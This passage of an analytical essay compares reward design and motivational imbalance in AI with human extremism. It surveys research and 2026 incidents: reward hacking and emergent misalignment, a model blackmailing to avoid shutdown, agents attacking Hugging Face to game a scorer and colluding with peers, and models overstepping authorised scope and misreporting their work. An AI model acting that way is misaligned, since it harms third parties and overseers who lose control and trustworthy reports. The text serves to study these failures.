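A simpler example shows how a missing concern differs from an outweighed one. Suppose 9 units are divided among three goods in amounts *a*, *b* and *c*, and the true value is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. Different rewards lead to the following divisions.

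| Reward | Units of each good | True value |
|---|---|---|
| √*a* + √*b* + √*c* | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |
| 3√*a* + √*b* + √*c* | 7.36, 0.82, 0.82 | 4.52 |
| 3*a* + *b* + *c* | 9, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| *a* | 9, 0, 0 | 3.00 |

The last reward omits two of the goods. Both end at zero, as the first theorem predicts, and the loss is limited because neither can fall below zero. In the second row, the reward gives the first good three times the weight of the others, but it has the same diminishing returns as the true value, so the other goods still get something. The third row uses the same weights without diminishing returns, and the other goods get nothing. An observer who saw only the final division couldn't tell whether the designers had forgotten those goods or given them too little weight.

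Every reward designers write probably leaves something out, yet many AI systems are useful, so the theorem's assumptions must often fail. Most systems stop well short of the highest possible reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem alongside other work on limiting how hard a system optimises. Such limits would keep the system in the early stage, where the reward and the true value rise together. Omitted attributes may also support the rewarded ones. If users who are treated well bring in more revenue, the recommender gains nothing by treating them badly. The theorem is most worrying for capable systems that run for a long time, since they are more likely to use up the easy improvements.

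Later work shows that a reward can leave nothing out and still produce the wrong behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which the proxy reward correctly gives a large amount for the final goal but also gives a little for an intermediate stage. Suppose, for illustration, that the final goal brings 100 points but the system can reach it only once every 50 steps, an average of 2 points a step. If remaining at the intermediate stage brings 5 points a step, the system scores higher by never finishing. Similarly, a person may save for a family and end up neglecting the family to save. This differs somewhat from Kruglanski's imbalance, in which the end stays the same and the person becomes less selective about means, but an outsider might find the two hard to tell apart.

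### Whether one number can carry many concerns

Some researchers think the problem comes from combining all of a system's goals into a single number, called a scalar. In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a scalar reward could be enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a system rewarded with one point for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and start a company to collect more. They added that a scalar can represent several objectives as a weighted combination.

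Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an intelligent system needs a separate reward for each objective. They compared the pebble collector to the thought experiment about a machine that takes over the world to make paperclips. In Kruglanski's terms, all the abilities in the pebble example are means of getting pebbles, and nothing in the example would limit the means the system uses.

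Their main technical argument is that a weighted sum can't produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose a system has to choose between three plans. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. With equal weights of one half, the two extreme plans each score 5 and the compromise scores 4. Any other weights favour one of the extreme plans even more. So a designer can't get the compromise by adjusting the weights, and giving two concerns equal importance doesn't guarantee balanced behaviour.

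Silver and his co-authors have a good answer to this example, because a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, the compromise would get 4 and the extreme plans would get 0. This is more complicated when the designers care about totals over a long period, because reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards step by step. But the designers could give the system a running record of each total.

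Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent a strict ranking of concerns, in which speed matters only when options are equally safe. This is true when both safety and speed can vary continuously. In practice, a very large penalty for danger comes close, but the designers have to know how large to make it.

The other disagreement is about whether an animal's drives can reduce to one fixed reward. Vamplew and colleagues argue that they can't, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and because the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. This is good evidence that animals have several drives whose importance changes. But evolution produced those drives by selecting only for reproductive success. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a system trained on one number could likewise develop several internal rewards, but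 they think it's more practical to design them. They're probably right that designed rewards are easier to check. Their concession means we can't infer that a system has only one concern from the fact that it was trained on one number.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects to another example from Silver and his co-authors, a kitchen robot that learns many skills by maximising cleanliness. He points out that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean by getting rid of the pets, children and parents who make the mess. The designers could add penalties for this to the reward, but Glukhov replies that they would then have to know in advance what the robot must not do, and recheck their rules whenever the household changes, for example when the family gets a parakeet.

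This problem is serious, and separate rewards don't solve it. Scoring cleanliness, speed and electricity use separately is no safer than combining them in a single number if both leave out the children. The comparison with extremism depends more on what a reward leaves out than on whether it is one number or several. The best argument for separate rewards is that they let people see what the system is giving up. If a robot gains ten points for speed and loses nine for safety, a single total shows only a gain of one, but separate scores show the safety loss, which would probably alarm someone.

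### Whether a system pursues the reward that trained it

All of these arguments assume that the trained system tries to get reward, or at least acts as if it does. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward shapes a system during training by strengthening whatever internal processes produced the rewarded action. This doesn't mean that the system represents the reward itself, let alone values it.

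For example, parents might give a child sweets for tidying her room. She might learn to like sweets, to like a tidy room, or just to tidy out of habit. All three would have earned her the same sweets, so we can't tell from how well the training worked which one she learned. Turner thinks we should ask what concerns a particular history of rewards would produce, without assuming that it would produce a concern for reward.

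Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system trained by reinforcement learning goes on trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, even after the rewards stop. They compare a capable system to a bear that learns tricks for fish as a cub but can simply take the fish once it is a full-grown grizzly. A system that understood computers could notice that each of its past successes put a high number in some memory location. It could then get the highest possible reward at every moment by taking control of that location, and it would have a reason to stop people from interfering. They cite a proof that, under fairly mild assumptions, this kind of tampering earns the most reward in the long run.

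The proof shows what the best possible policy would do, which may not be the policy that training finds. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system presumably won't get a chance to tamper during training, so training can't directly reinforce tampering. They expect a clever enough system to work out the advantage of tampering by reasoning. But the system would act on this reasoning only if it already wanted reward, and Turner disputes that it would want reward.

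Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment that fits Turner's view better than their own. Other researchers rewarded a game-playing system only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It had not learned to seek the coin or to seek reward in general. The example does show, as Bengio and colleagues say, that a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward.

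Turner's argument is weaker when the scoring is flawed. If a scorer sometimes gives high marks to bad work that looks good, a system that aims to satisfy the scorer will earn more reward than one that aims to do good work. Each time this happens, training strengthens the tendency to satisfy the scorer. The system could therefore drift towards pursuing the score, or something very close to it, even if it did not want reward at first. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out how often systems drift in this way.

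The two views differ on what a balanced reward can achieve. If Turner is right, training on a single reward might produce a system with several concerns that limit one another, but a balanced reward might also produce a system dominated by one odd goal, like running to the end of the level. If Bengio and colleagues are right, a reward that combines twenty concerns could still produce a system with only one, the reward itself. In either case, designers couldn't tell from the reward alone whether the trained system was balanced, so they would have to examine the system.

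### Limits and targets as substitutes for balance

Designers can try to imitate motivational balance in two ways. A constrained reward lets the system increase one thing only if the others stay within set limits. A satiating reward stops rising once the system reaches a target, much as hunger stops after a meal. Both work fairly well in the example with three goods and nine units, as long as nothing goes wrong.

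| What the designers do | Units of each good | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the first good up to 4 units, and the rest stays evenly split | 4, 2.5, 2.5 | 5.16 |
| Use the same reward, but the rest all goes to the second good | 4, 5, 0 | 4.24 |
| Use the same reward, but the system takes everything for the first good | 9, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| Reward the first good, with at least 2 units for each of the others | 5, 2, 2 | 5.06 |
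| Reward the first good, with at least 2 units for the second only | 7, 2, 0 | 4.06 |

The satiating reward in the top row gives 5.16, almost as much as the ideal 5.20, even though it omits two of the goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't cover this reward, because they assume one that always rises. But the first three divisions all earn the same reward, so satiation removes the system's reason to take more than 4 units without giving it a reason to stop there or to share the rest evenly.

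A system that can't measure perfectly may even have a reason to keep taking units. If it assigns only a 90% probability to having 4 units, taking another makes it more likely to have reached the target. This could continue for a long time, much as an anxious person keeps checking that the door is locked. The designers also have to choose the target well, because with a target of 8 and the rest split evenly, the value falls to 4.24.

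Constraints give the system a reason to leave the other goods alone, but only the goods the designers list. If they leave out the third good, it falls to zero, as it would without constraints. A limit on the average number of collisions may also permit a rare but terrible one. Bengio and colleagues expect that when a safety goal conflicts with a system's main goal, the system will look for loopholes in the safety goal. A person has less reason to do this if safety is one of the things they want.

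One common way of training with constraints works more like a human need. The training procedure raises the penalty for collisions when the robot has too many of them and lowers it when the robot has few. A neglected concern therefore becomes more urgent, as hunger does. But this adjustment usually happens only during training. Once the robot is in use, the penalty may no longer change, even if collisions become frequent.

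Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter constraint, under which the robot may not change anything its reward leaves out. Any increase in a suitably chosen reward is then a true improvement. They acknowledge that this is hard to achieve when the reward omits many attributes and the designers don't know all of them.

Their other proposal is for people to look at the state of the world at regular intervals and choose a new reward each time. Combined with the strict constraint, this lets people have the robot rebalance two attributes at a time, the one where an extra unit of resources would do the most good and the one where it would do the least. Suppose the three goods start at 7, 1 and 1, with a value of 4.65. The robot begins by evening out the first two, giving 4, 4 and 1, with a value of 5.00. It then evens out one of the larger goods and the smallest, giving 4, 2.5 and 2.5, with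 a value of 5.16. Further rounds bring the goods closer to 3 each.

In this arrangement, people direct the robot's attention to whatever it has neglected, as competing needs do within a person. This works only if they notice the neglect in time and the robot lets them change its reward. Muraven's design would make such changes difficult. He expects that removing or changing one of his agent's goals after training would probably cause a catastrophic failure, and he counts this resistance to change as one of the design's strengths. But the same resistance would prevent the designers from later adding something important they had left out.

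## Experiments and incidents with trained AI systems

Nobody seems to have trained a system specifically to test for motivational imbalance, the pursuit of one thing at the expense of everything else, but several experiments come close. In 2026, AI agents (language models that can act on a computer as well as write) also broke limits their developers had set, and outside researchers examined why.

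When a system breaks a rule, the relevant concern may be missing, outweighed or shielded. A fourth possibility is that the system respects the rule but does not realise that it applies. For example, a new employee who would never knowingly read confidential files may open one that nobody has labelled.

### Language models that lose their balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can manage several things at once over a long period. At each step of a simple simulation, a model read a few numbers, including the reward for its last action, and chose how much to consume. Some quantities had a target, like body temperature, and both too much and too little were harmful. Others brought less and less benefit as the model consumed more. The researchers ran two models ten times on each of four tests, with 100 steps per run. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like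 LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports the results.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that grows back | One model took too little and the other too much, though it never used up the resource |
| Keep one quantity near a target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models often pushed one quantity far past its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
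| Divide a limited amount between two goods with diminishing returns | Both models often maximised one good and ignored the other, but did much better with a hint to balance them |

The models often did well for many steps before they failed, and they usually didn't recover. Lack of memory doesn't explain this, because the record of earlier steps was still far from filling their context windows. *Vending-Bench*, in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, also found no clear link between breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up.

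The test with two targets is the most informative. The two quantities were independent, so controlling one did not interfere with controlling the other. A model that gave the neglected quantity any weight would still have had a reason to correct it, so the other quantity's greater importance is unlikely to explain the neglect. The model had also kept both quantities near their targets earlier in the same run, so inability or a misunderstanding of the instruction is presumably not the cause. The remaining possibility is that the model stopped taking the neglected quantity into account, which is what shielding would look like from the outside.

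Other details don't fit motivational imbalance. The model kept increasing one quantity past its target, which lowered its reward for that quantity, whereas even a starving person who will eat anything stops when full. In one run, a model neglected both quantities, which a dominant goal can't explain. The objective that took over could also differ between runs, so the models don't seem to have had a lasting preference for either one.

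Pihlakas and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which they call self-imitation. A language model is trained to continue text, and by step 50 most of the text in its context is a list of its own earlier choices. If the last few happened to rise, the model may continue the rise regardless of the target. Researchers could test this by replacing the recent choices in that list with balanced ones partway through a run. If the model was only continuing a pattern, it should go back to balanced choices. If one objective had come to dominate, the edit shouldn't help for long.

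They also suspect that developers train language models on a plain weighted sum of objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With such a sum, a system can often do best by maximising one objective and ignoring the rest, as in the earlier example where one good got all nine units. This may partly explain the behaviour, but not why the models balanced the objectives well at first. It's also not clear that a habit from training would carry over to a simulation in which the model can read, at every step, that its reward is falling.

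Each test had only ten runs, so the failure rates are very uncertain. A model that failed five of them could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The models are also old, since most of the work dates from a hackathon in early 2025. Newer agents still drift, but not always towards maximising something. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tested agents on jobs that last for weeks, such as delivering a daily digest. In one run, an agent based on a Claude Haiku model worked normally for the first week and then slept for three weeks. Though only a single run, it suggests that long tasks can make an agent lose track of its instructions in several ways, only some of which look like extremism.

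Kruglanski counts addiction as a form of imbalance, and Pihlakas and colleagues cite an experiment on gambling. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* had models play simulated slot machines. The models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes, and they showed habits common in human gamblers, such as chasing losses. The bankruptcies alone aren't strong evidence of anything like craving, because a player who can bet everything on one spin will go bankrupt more often than one restricted to small bets, even if both choose at random. The loss chasing is more suggestive, but continuing a pattern could also produce it.

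### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

BioBlue tested finished models without training them on the tasks. To find out whether training can cause an imbalance, researchers have to train a model to do something narrow and see what else changes. Reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, is the obvious thing to study, because a model that hacks puts the score ahead of what its designers wanted.

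Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* reported that after a model learned to reward hack in the kind of reinforcement learning companies use on real products, it began to behave badly in other ways too. This spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to others is called emergent misalignment. *School of reward hacks* reported a similar spread from hacking on harmless tasks.

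This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a single reward can weaken a model's other concerns. If passing tests had become the model's dominant goal, it should misbehave only where that helps it pass tests. If a coding assistant that has learned to cheat on tests also gives a stranger dangerous medical advice, that goal can't explain the advice, because giving it doesn't help the assistant pass anything.

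A better explanation may be that training changes the character the model plays. Models learn from human writing, in which people who cheat at one thing often do other bad things too, so a model rewarded for cheating might come to act like that sort of person in general. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which Pihlakas and colleagues also quote, makes this more plausible. It found that training ties models only loosely to their usual helpful character, and that models sometimes slip out of it during a conversation. Keeping a model's internal activity within a certain range made its behaviour more stable. A change of character and a dominant goal can both lead to rule-breaking, but only the first predicts bad behaviour that serves no purpose.

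The framing of the task also matters. In inoculation prompting, researchers instruct the model during training to misbehave, and it behaves better later, without that instruction. A model that cheats because someone asked it to has less reason to become a cheat in general. In the same way, a boxer can hit people for a living without becoming violent at home, because he understands the hitting as part of the sport.

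The bad behaviour in training is the same with or without the instruction, which is important for the comparison with extremism. If training on that behaviour only made one goal stronger and the others weaker, the wording shouldn't make much difference. The results fit Alex Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever process produced the action, which can be obedience in one case and dishonesty in another. They also differ from Kruglanski's account of human violence, in which a narrative that legitimises violence leads to more of it.

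However, inoculation may work less well than it seems to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that a model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a trigger is present. Riché and nielsrolf (2026) raise the related problem that a model may learn to associate the bad behaviour with particular circumstances. If those circumstances resemble the training prompt, the model hasn't become more honest in general. Researchers would have to test it both in situations that resemble its training and in ones that don't.

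### Threats, failure and single-minded instructions

A model's situation can also put it under pressure, without any further training. In some of Anthropic's experiments, a model threatened with shutdown blackmails a person. The goal in these experiments comes from the instructions or the scenario, so even a clear result wouldn't show that training on one reward caused an imbalance. It could still show how a model behaves once one goal is at stake.

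The most useful work on this is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which Pihlakas and colleagues quote. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. The pattern for desperation had a causal role in the blackmail and in reward hacking, where a model that kept failing software tests came up with a "cheating" solution. Suppressing the pattern for calm had a similar effect.

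This is closer to Kruglanski's theory than anything in BioBlue. A person who keeps failing to get something they badly want may become willing to use means they would normally reject, and repeated failure seems to affect the model similarly. The finding requires only that this internal pattern affects what the model does, not that the model feels desperate. But the quoted results don't show how the pattern leads to cheating. The pattern might make passing the tests matter enough to outweigh honesty, or it might stop the model from considering honesty at all.

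*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) applies the same idea to environmental concerns. It asks whether a model that makes ecologically sound choices in ordinary conditions still does so when it has a quota to meet, faces being decommissioned, or is told to treat one metric as the sole objective. That last instruction tells the model to ignore the environment, so a model that complies may only be doing as it was told. If the model stops protecting a river because it has a quota, that is better evidence that one concern has displaced another, since a quota doesn't tell it to ignore anything.

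Agents can also lose track of a goal without any threat or quota. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term goal drift for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. In one example, several agents search for answers to a question and another checks them. The checker keeps sending the answers back for revision until a task that was going well fails, though each rejection may look reasonable on its own. This is probably the mildest form of imbalance in the literature on agents and one of the easiest to explain without shielding, since the checker was instructed to check answers.

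### Training that keeps other concerns in place

If an incomplete reward can weaken a concern, a more complete one might preserve it, but there is little evidence for this. *Beyond the greenwash* examines a preference for outcomes that are good for people, for the living world and for the AI system's own continued capability. It cites earlier work in which a small amount of training strongly increased models' preference for biological solutions to technical problems, but expresses doubt that this would make them better at looking after the planet. That doubt seems right, since a model could prefer designs based on nature and still approve a plan to cut down a forest. The paper also cites research showing that the effects of safety training are often "only a few tokens deep", meaning that it mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

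In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI attributes the improvements in alignment to changes ranging from the model's initial training text to how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. If this is correct, a company can train a more capable agent without weakening its respect for limits. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether grading the model on respecting boundaries helped.

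The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got results that are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. The model carried out an unauthorised attack on other organisations' software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation.

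These figures count completed attacks, so greater skill could also explain some of the difference. For example, if both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs despite being equally willing. To compare how well the models respect limits, we'd need to know how often each one tried. Still, no rate of attempts that could produce these results would be reassuring.

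AISI's observations about how the model reasoned are more useful here than the percentages. Astra sometimes noted that an action was outside its permitted scope but went ahead because the action was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The model was plainly still considering the limit, so shielding is a poor explanation. The first justification suggests that the limit counted for less than finishing the task, and the second that the model thought the limit didn't quite apply. But in some tests the model still carried out attacks after AISI had told it that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment, which makes an honest misunderstanding hard to believe in those runs.

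### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible. It allowed three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack.

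Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, The Decoder had described it as an attempt to steal the solutions to the test.

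Many of the agents had concluded that their task had no legitimate solution. An agent that cared about solving the task would then have had nothing left to do but report that it couldn't. These agents instead spent days looking for a way to get a passing score. Turner's critics expect this pattern, in which a system ends up pursuing the score or something very close to it. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Reece (2026), the agents also rarely "gave up", even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks as they put more reasoning effort into a task.

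The link between effort and risk would fit shielding, since an agent that tries harder should be more likely to overlook its limits. But two other effects of longer reasoning would produce the same link even if the agent's respect for limits never changed. The agent tries the safe options first and runs out of them, and it has more time to think of risky ones.

The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence against shielding. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. So most of these agents had learned that the activity was wrong and recognised that this applied to what they were about to do. Either other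 considerations outweighed this concern, or the agents could write about it but it had never had much influence on their actions.

A few agents held back. One chose not to take part at all because it judged the activity to be malicious. Another, which had played a major part in starting the attack, vetoed a plan to deceive people at Hugging Face. This second agent is a bit like Gandhi in the earlier discussion because it kept one limit while abandoning others, though its cause was much less admirable. The veto is hard to explain if the agent had stopped considering ethics altogether.

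The most striking parallel with human extremism is that some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one that reasoned "We should obey collective" before agreeing to an experiment that would make it fail. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this, so the simplest single-reward explanation is wrong for these agents. Kruglanski would probably attribute the sacrifice to the network, which in his theory gives people both a reason to sacrifice and an audience.

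But in most of these sacrifices, the agent had little to lose. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recruited others, seeking out those with little budget left and pressing them to take part. One recruiter argued that its target had already seen a forbidden answer and so had no score to lose. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up almost nothing by helping the group. This looks more like the theory's second route to imbalance, in which a competing concern fades because there is no hope of satisfying it, than like giving up a real chance of passing for the group's sake. To find out how much the agents valued the group, researchers would have to offer the same choice to agents that could still expect to pass.

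All of this relies on what the agents wrote, and the reasons someone gives for an action may not be the ones that caused it. The investigators also used AI to analyse the more than 70,000 messages and files, which were too many to read. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model, so the investigators couldn't run it again under different conditions to test what the agents said about their motives.

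The investigators studied only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration during one week in July, so they also did not cover how the agents came to be like this. They called the main model "highly persistent", which suggests that OpenAI may have trained it to keep going when a task gets difficult. Before they published their report, METR had argued, according to The Decoder, that investigations of serious incidents should examine what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced them. Such an investigation would be much more useful for deciding whether reward caused the problem.

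### Persistence and permission in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users. It continued without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Its explanations of what it had done were also less reliable.

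OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

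Such a trade-off could arise if a grader looks only at whether the agent finished the task. An agent that stops to ask for permission hasn't finished yet, so the grader would score this the same as giving up too early, and training would discourage both. Suppose an agent stops in 20% of its tasks, half of the time because it gives up too early and half because it needs permission. If training cuts both kinds of stopping by three quarters, the agent will give up too early in only 2.5% of tasks, which is an improvement. But it will also ask for permission in only 2.5% of tasks, when it should ask in 10%.

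If this is what happened, the model might have learned that asking is a kind of failure, and wasn't necessarily more obsessed with finishing than its predecessor. Training would then have weakened the concern, which resembles the fading of a competing need and involves no shielding. But the reports give no rates for any of these behaviours, and OpenAI hasn't identified the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This might work well for asking permission, which is easy to recognise, but it would help less with limits that nobody has thought to include in the grading.

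OpenAI may find the problem hard to isolate, because a separate incident in September involved a different model. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, that model, which was meant to work offline, got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. So at least two of its models had gone beyond their limits within a few months of the attack on Hugging Face, and the company paused much of its work on its most capable models.

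### A test for shielding in AI systems

None of these cases shows clearly that an AI system stopped considering a limit because it was pursuing something else. BioBlue comes closest, but self-imitation explains it at least as well. Researchers could test for this shielding much more directly in a model than in a person, since they can run the same model thousands of times and measure its internal activity.

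Researchers could start with a coding task and a rule, such as not changing the tests that the program has to pass. They would first check that the model follows the rule when the task is easy, and that it can say correctly whether the rule covers the case. They would then vary the pressure, for example by having the model fail once or twenty times before it has a chance to cheat. Separately, they would vary how much harm the cheating does. In one version it would affect a practice exercise, and in another it would hide a fault in simulated hospital software.

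Suppose the model, under low pressure, cheats in 10% of runs when the harm is small and 1% when it is serious. If high pressure raises these figures to 60% and 20%, the model still cheats less when the harm is serious, but it gives passing more weight than before. If they rise to 60% and 60%, the severity of the harm no longer makes a difference, as shielding predicts. But a very strong preference can produce the same result, as it did with the activist, so the researchers would also need to offer an honest way to pass that takes no extra effort.

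The researchers would also measure whether the model still represents the rule internally, because the explanations predict different results. They could train a probe, a simple program that recognises a concept from a model's internal activity, to detect when the model is dealing with something it isn't allowed to do. They would train it on other tasks, then apply it just before the model decides whether to cheat.

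| Explanation | The harm becomes more serious | An equally easy honest way is available | Someone reminds the model that the rule applies | What the probe detects as pressure rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned to care about the rule | No change | The model is indifferent | Little change | Nothing, or a signal that doesn't affect its choice |
| The rule is outweighed | It cheats less | It takes the honest way | Little change | A steady signal |
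| The model no longer considers the rule | No change | The model is indifferent | It cheats less, at least for a while | A fading signal |
| The model doesn't realise that the rule applies | No change, unless the harm makes the rule obvious | The model is indifferent | It cheats less | A weak signal even under low pressure |

A fading signal wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because after twenty failures the model is working from a much longer and messier record, which might make all sorts of information harder to detect. The researchers should therefore also track something irrelevant, such as the task's programming language. If that signal fades just as much, the fading isn't specific to the rule. The neutral words in the human experiments on goal shielding serve the same purpose.

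A steady signal could also mislead researchers, because a model can represent a rule without using it. They could check by removing the signal. Suppose that removing it raises cheating from 10% to 50% under low pressure but changes nothing under high pressure. Then the model was using the rule under low pressure and had stopped using it under high pressure, even though it still represented the rule. The researchers could also strengthen the signal under high pressure. If the model then stops cheating but tries just as hard to pass, they would have good evidence that the rule had been suppressed rather than outweighed.

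Anthropic's work on desperation suggests that researchers could vary the pressure without changing the task, by turning the pattern for desperation up or down. This would avoid the problem of the long record. If turning it up weakens the signal for the rule, and restoring that signal prevents the cheating, the model would have something much like goal shielding. If the signal stays strong while the cheating increases, desperation must work in some other way, most likely by increasing the weight the model gives to success.

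To find out whether training on one reward causes the suppression, researchers would have to run the same test on copies of a model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI has such copies, and in November 2026 it agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will use saved copies from training, among other things, to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers' intentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that another, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs. Neither plans to look for shielding specifically, but comparing copies could show whether a model gradually stopped taking a rule into account as the reward for finishing came to dominate.
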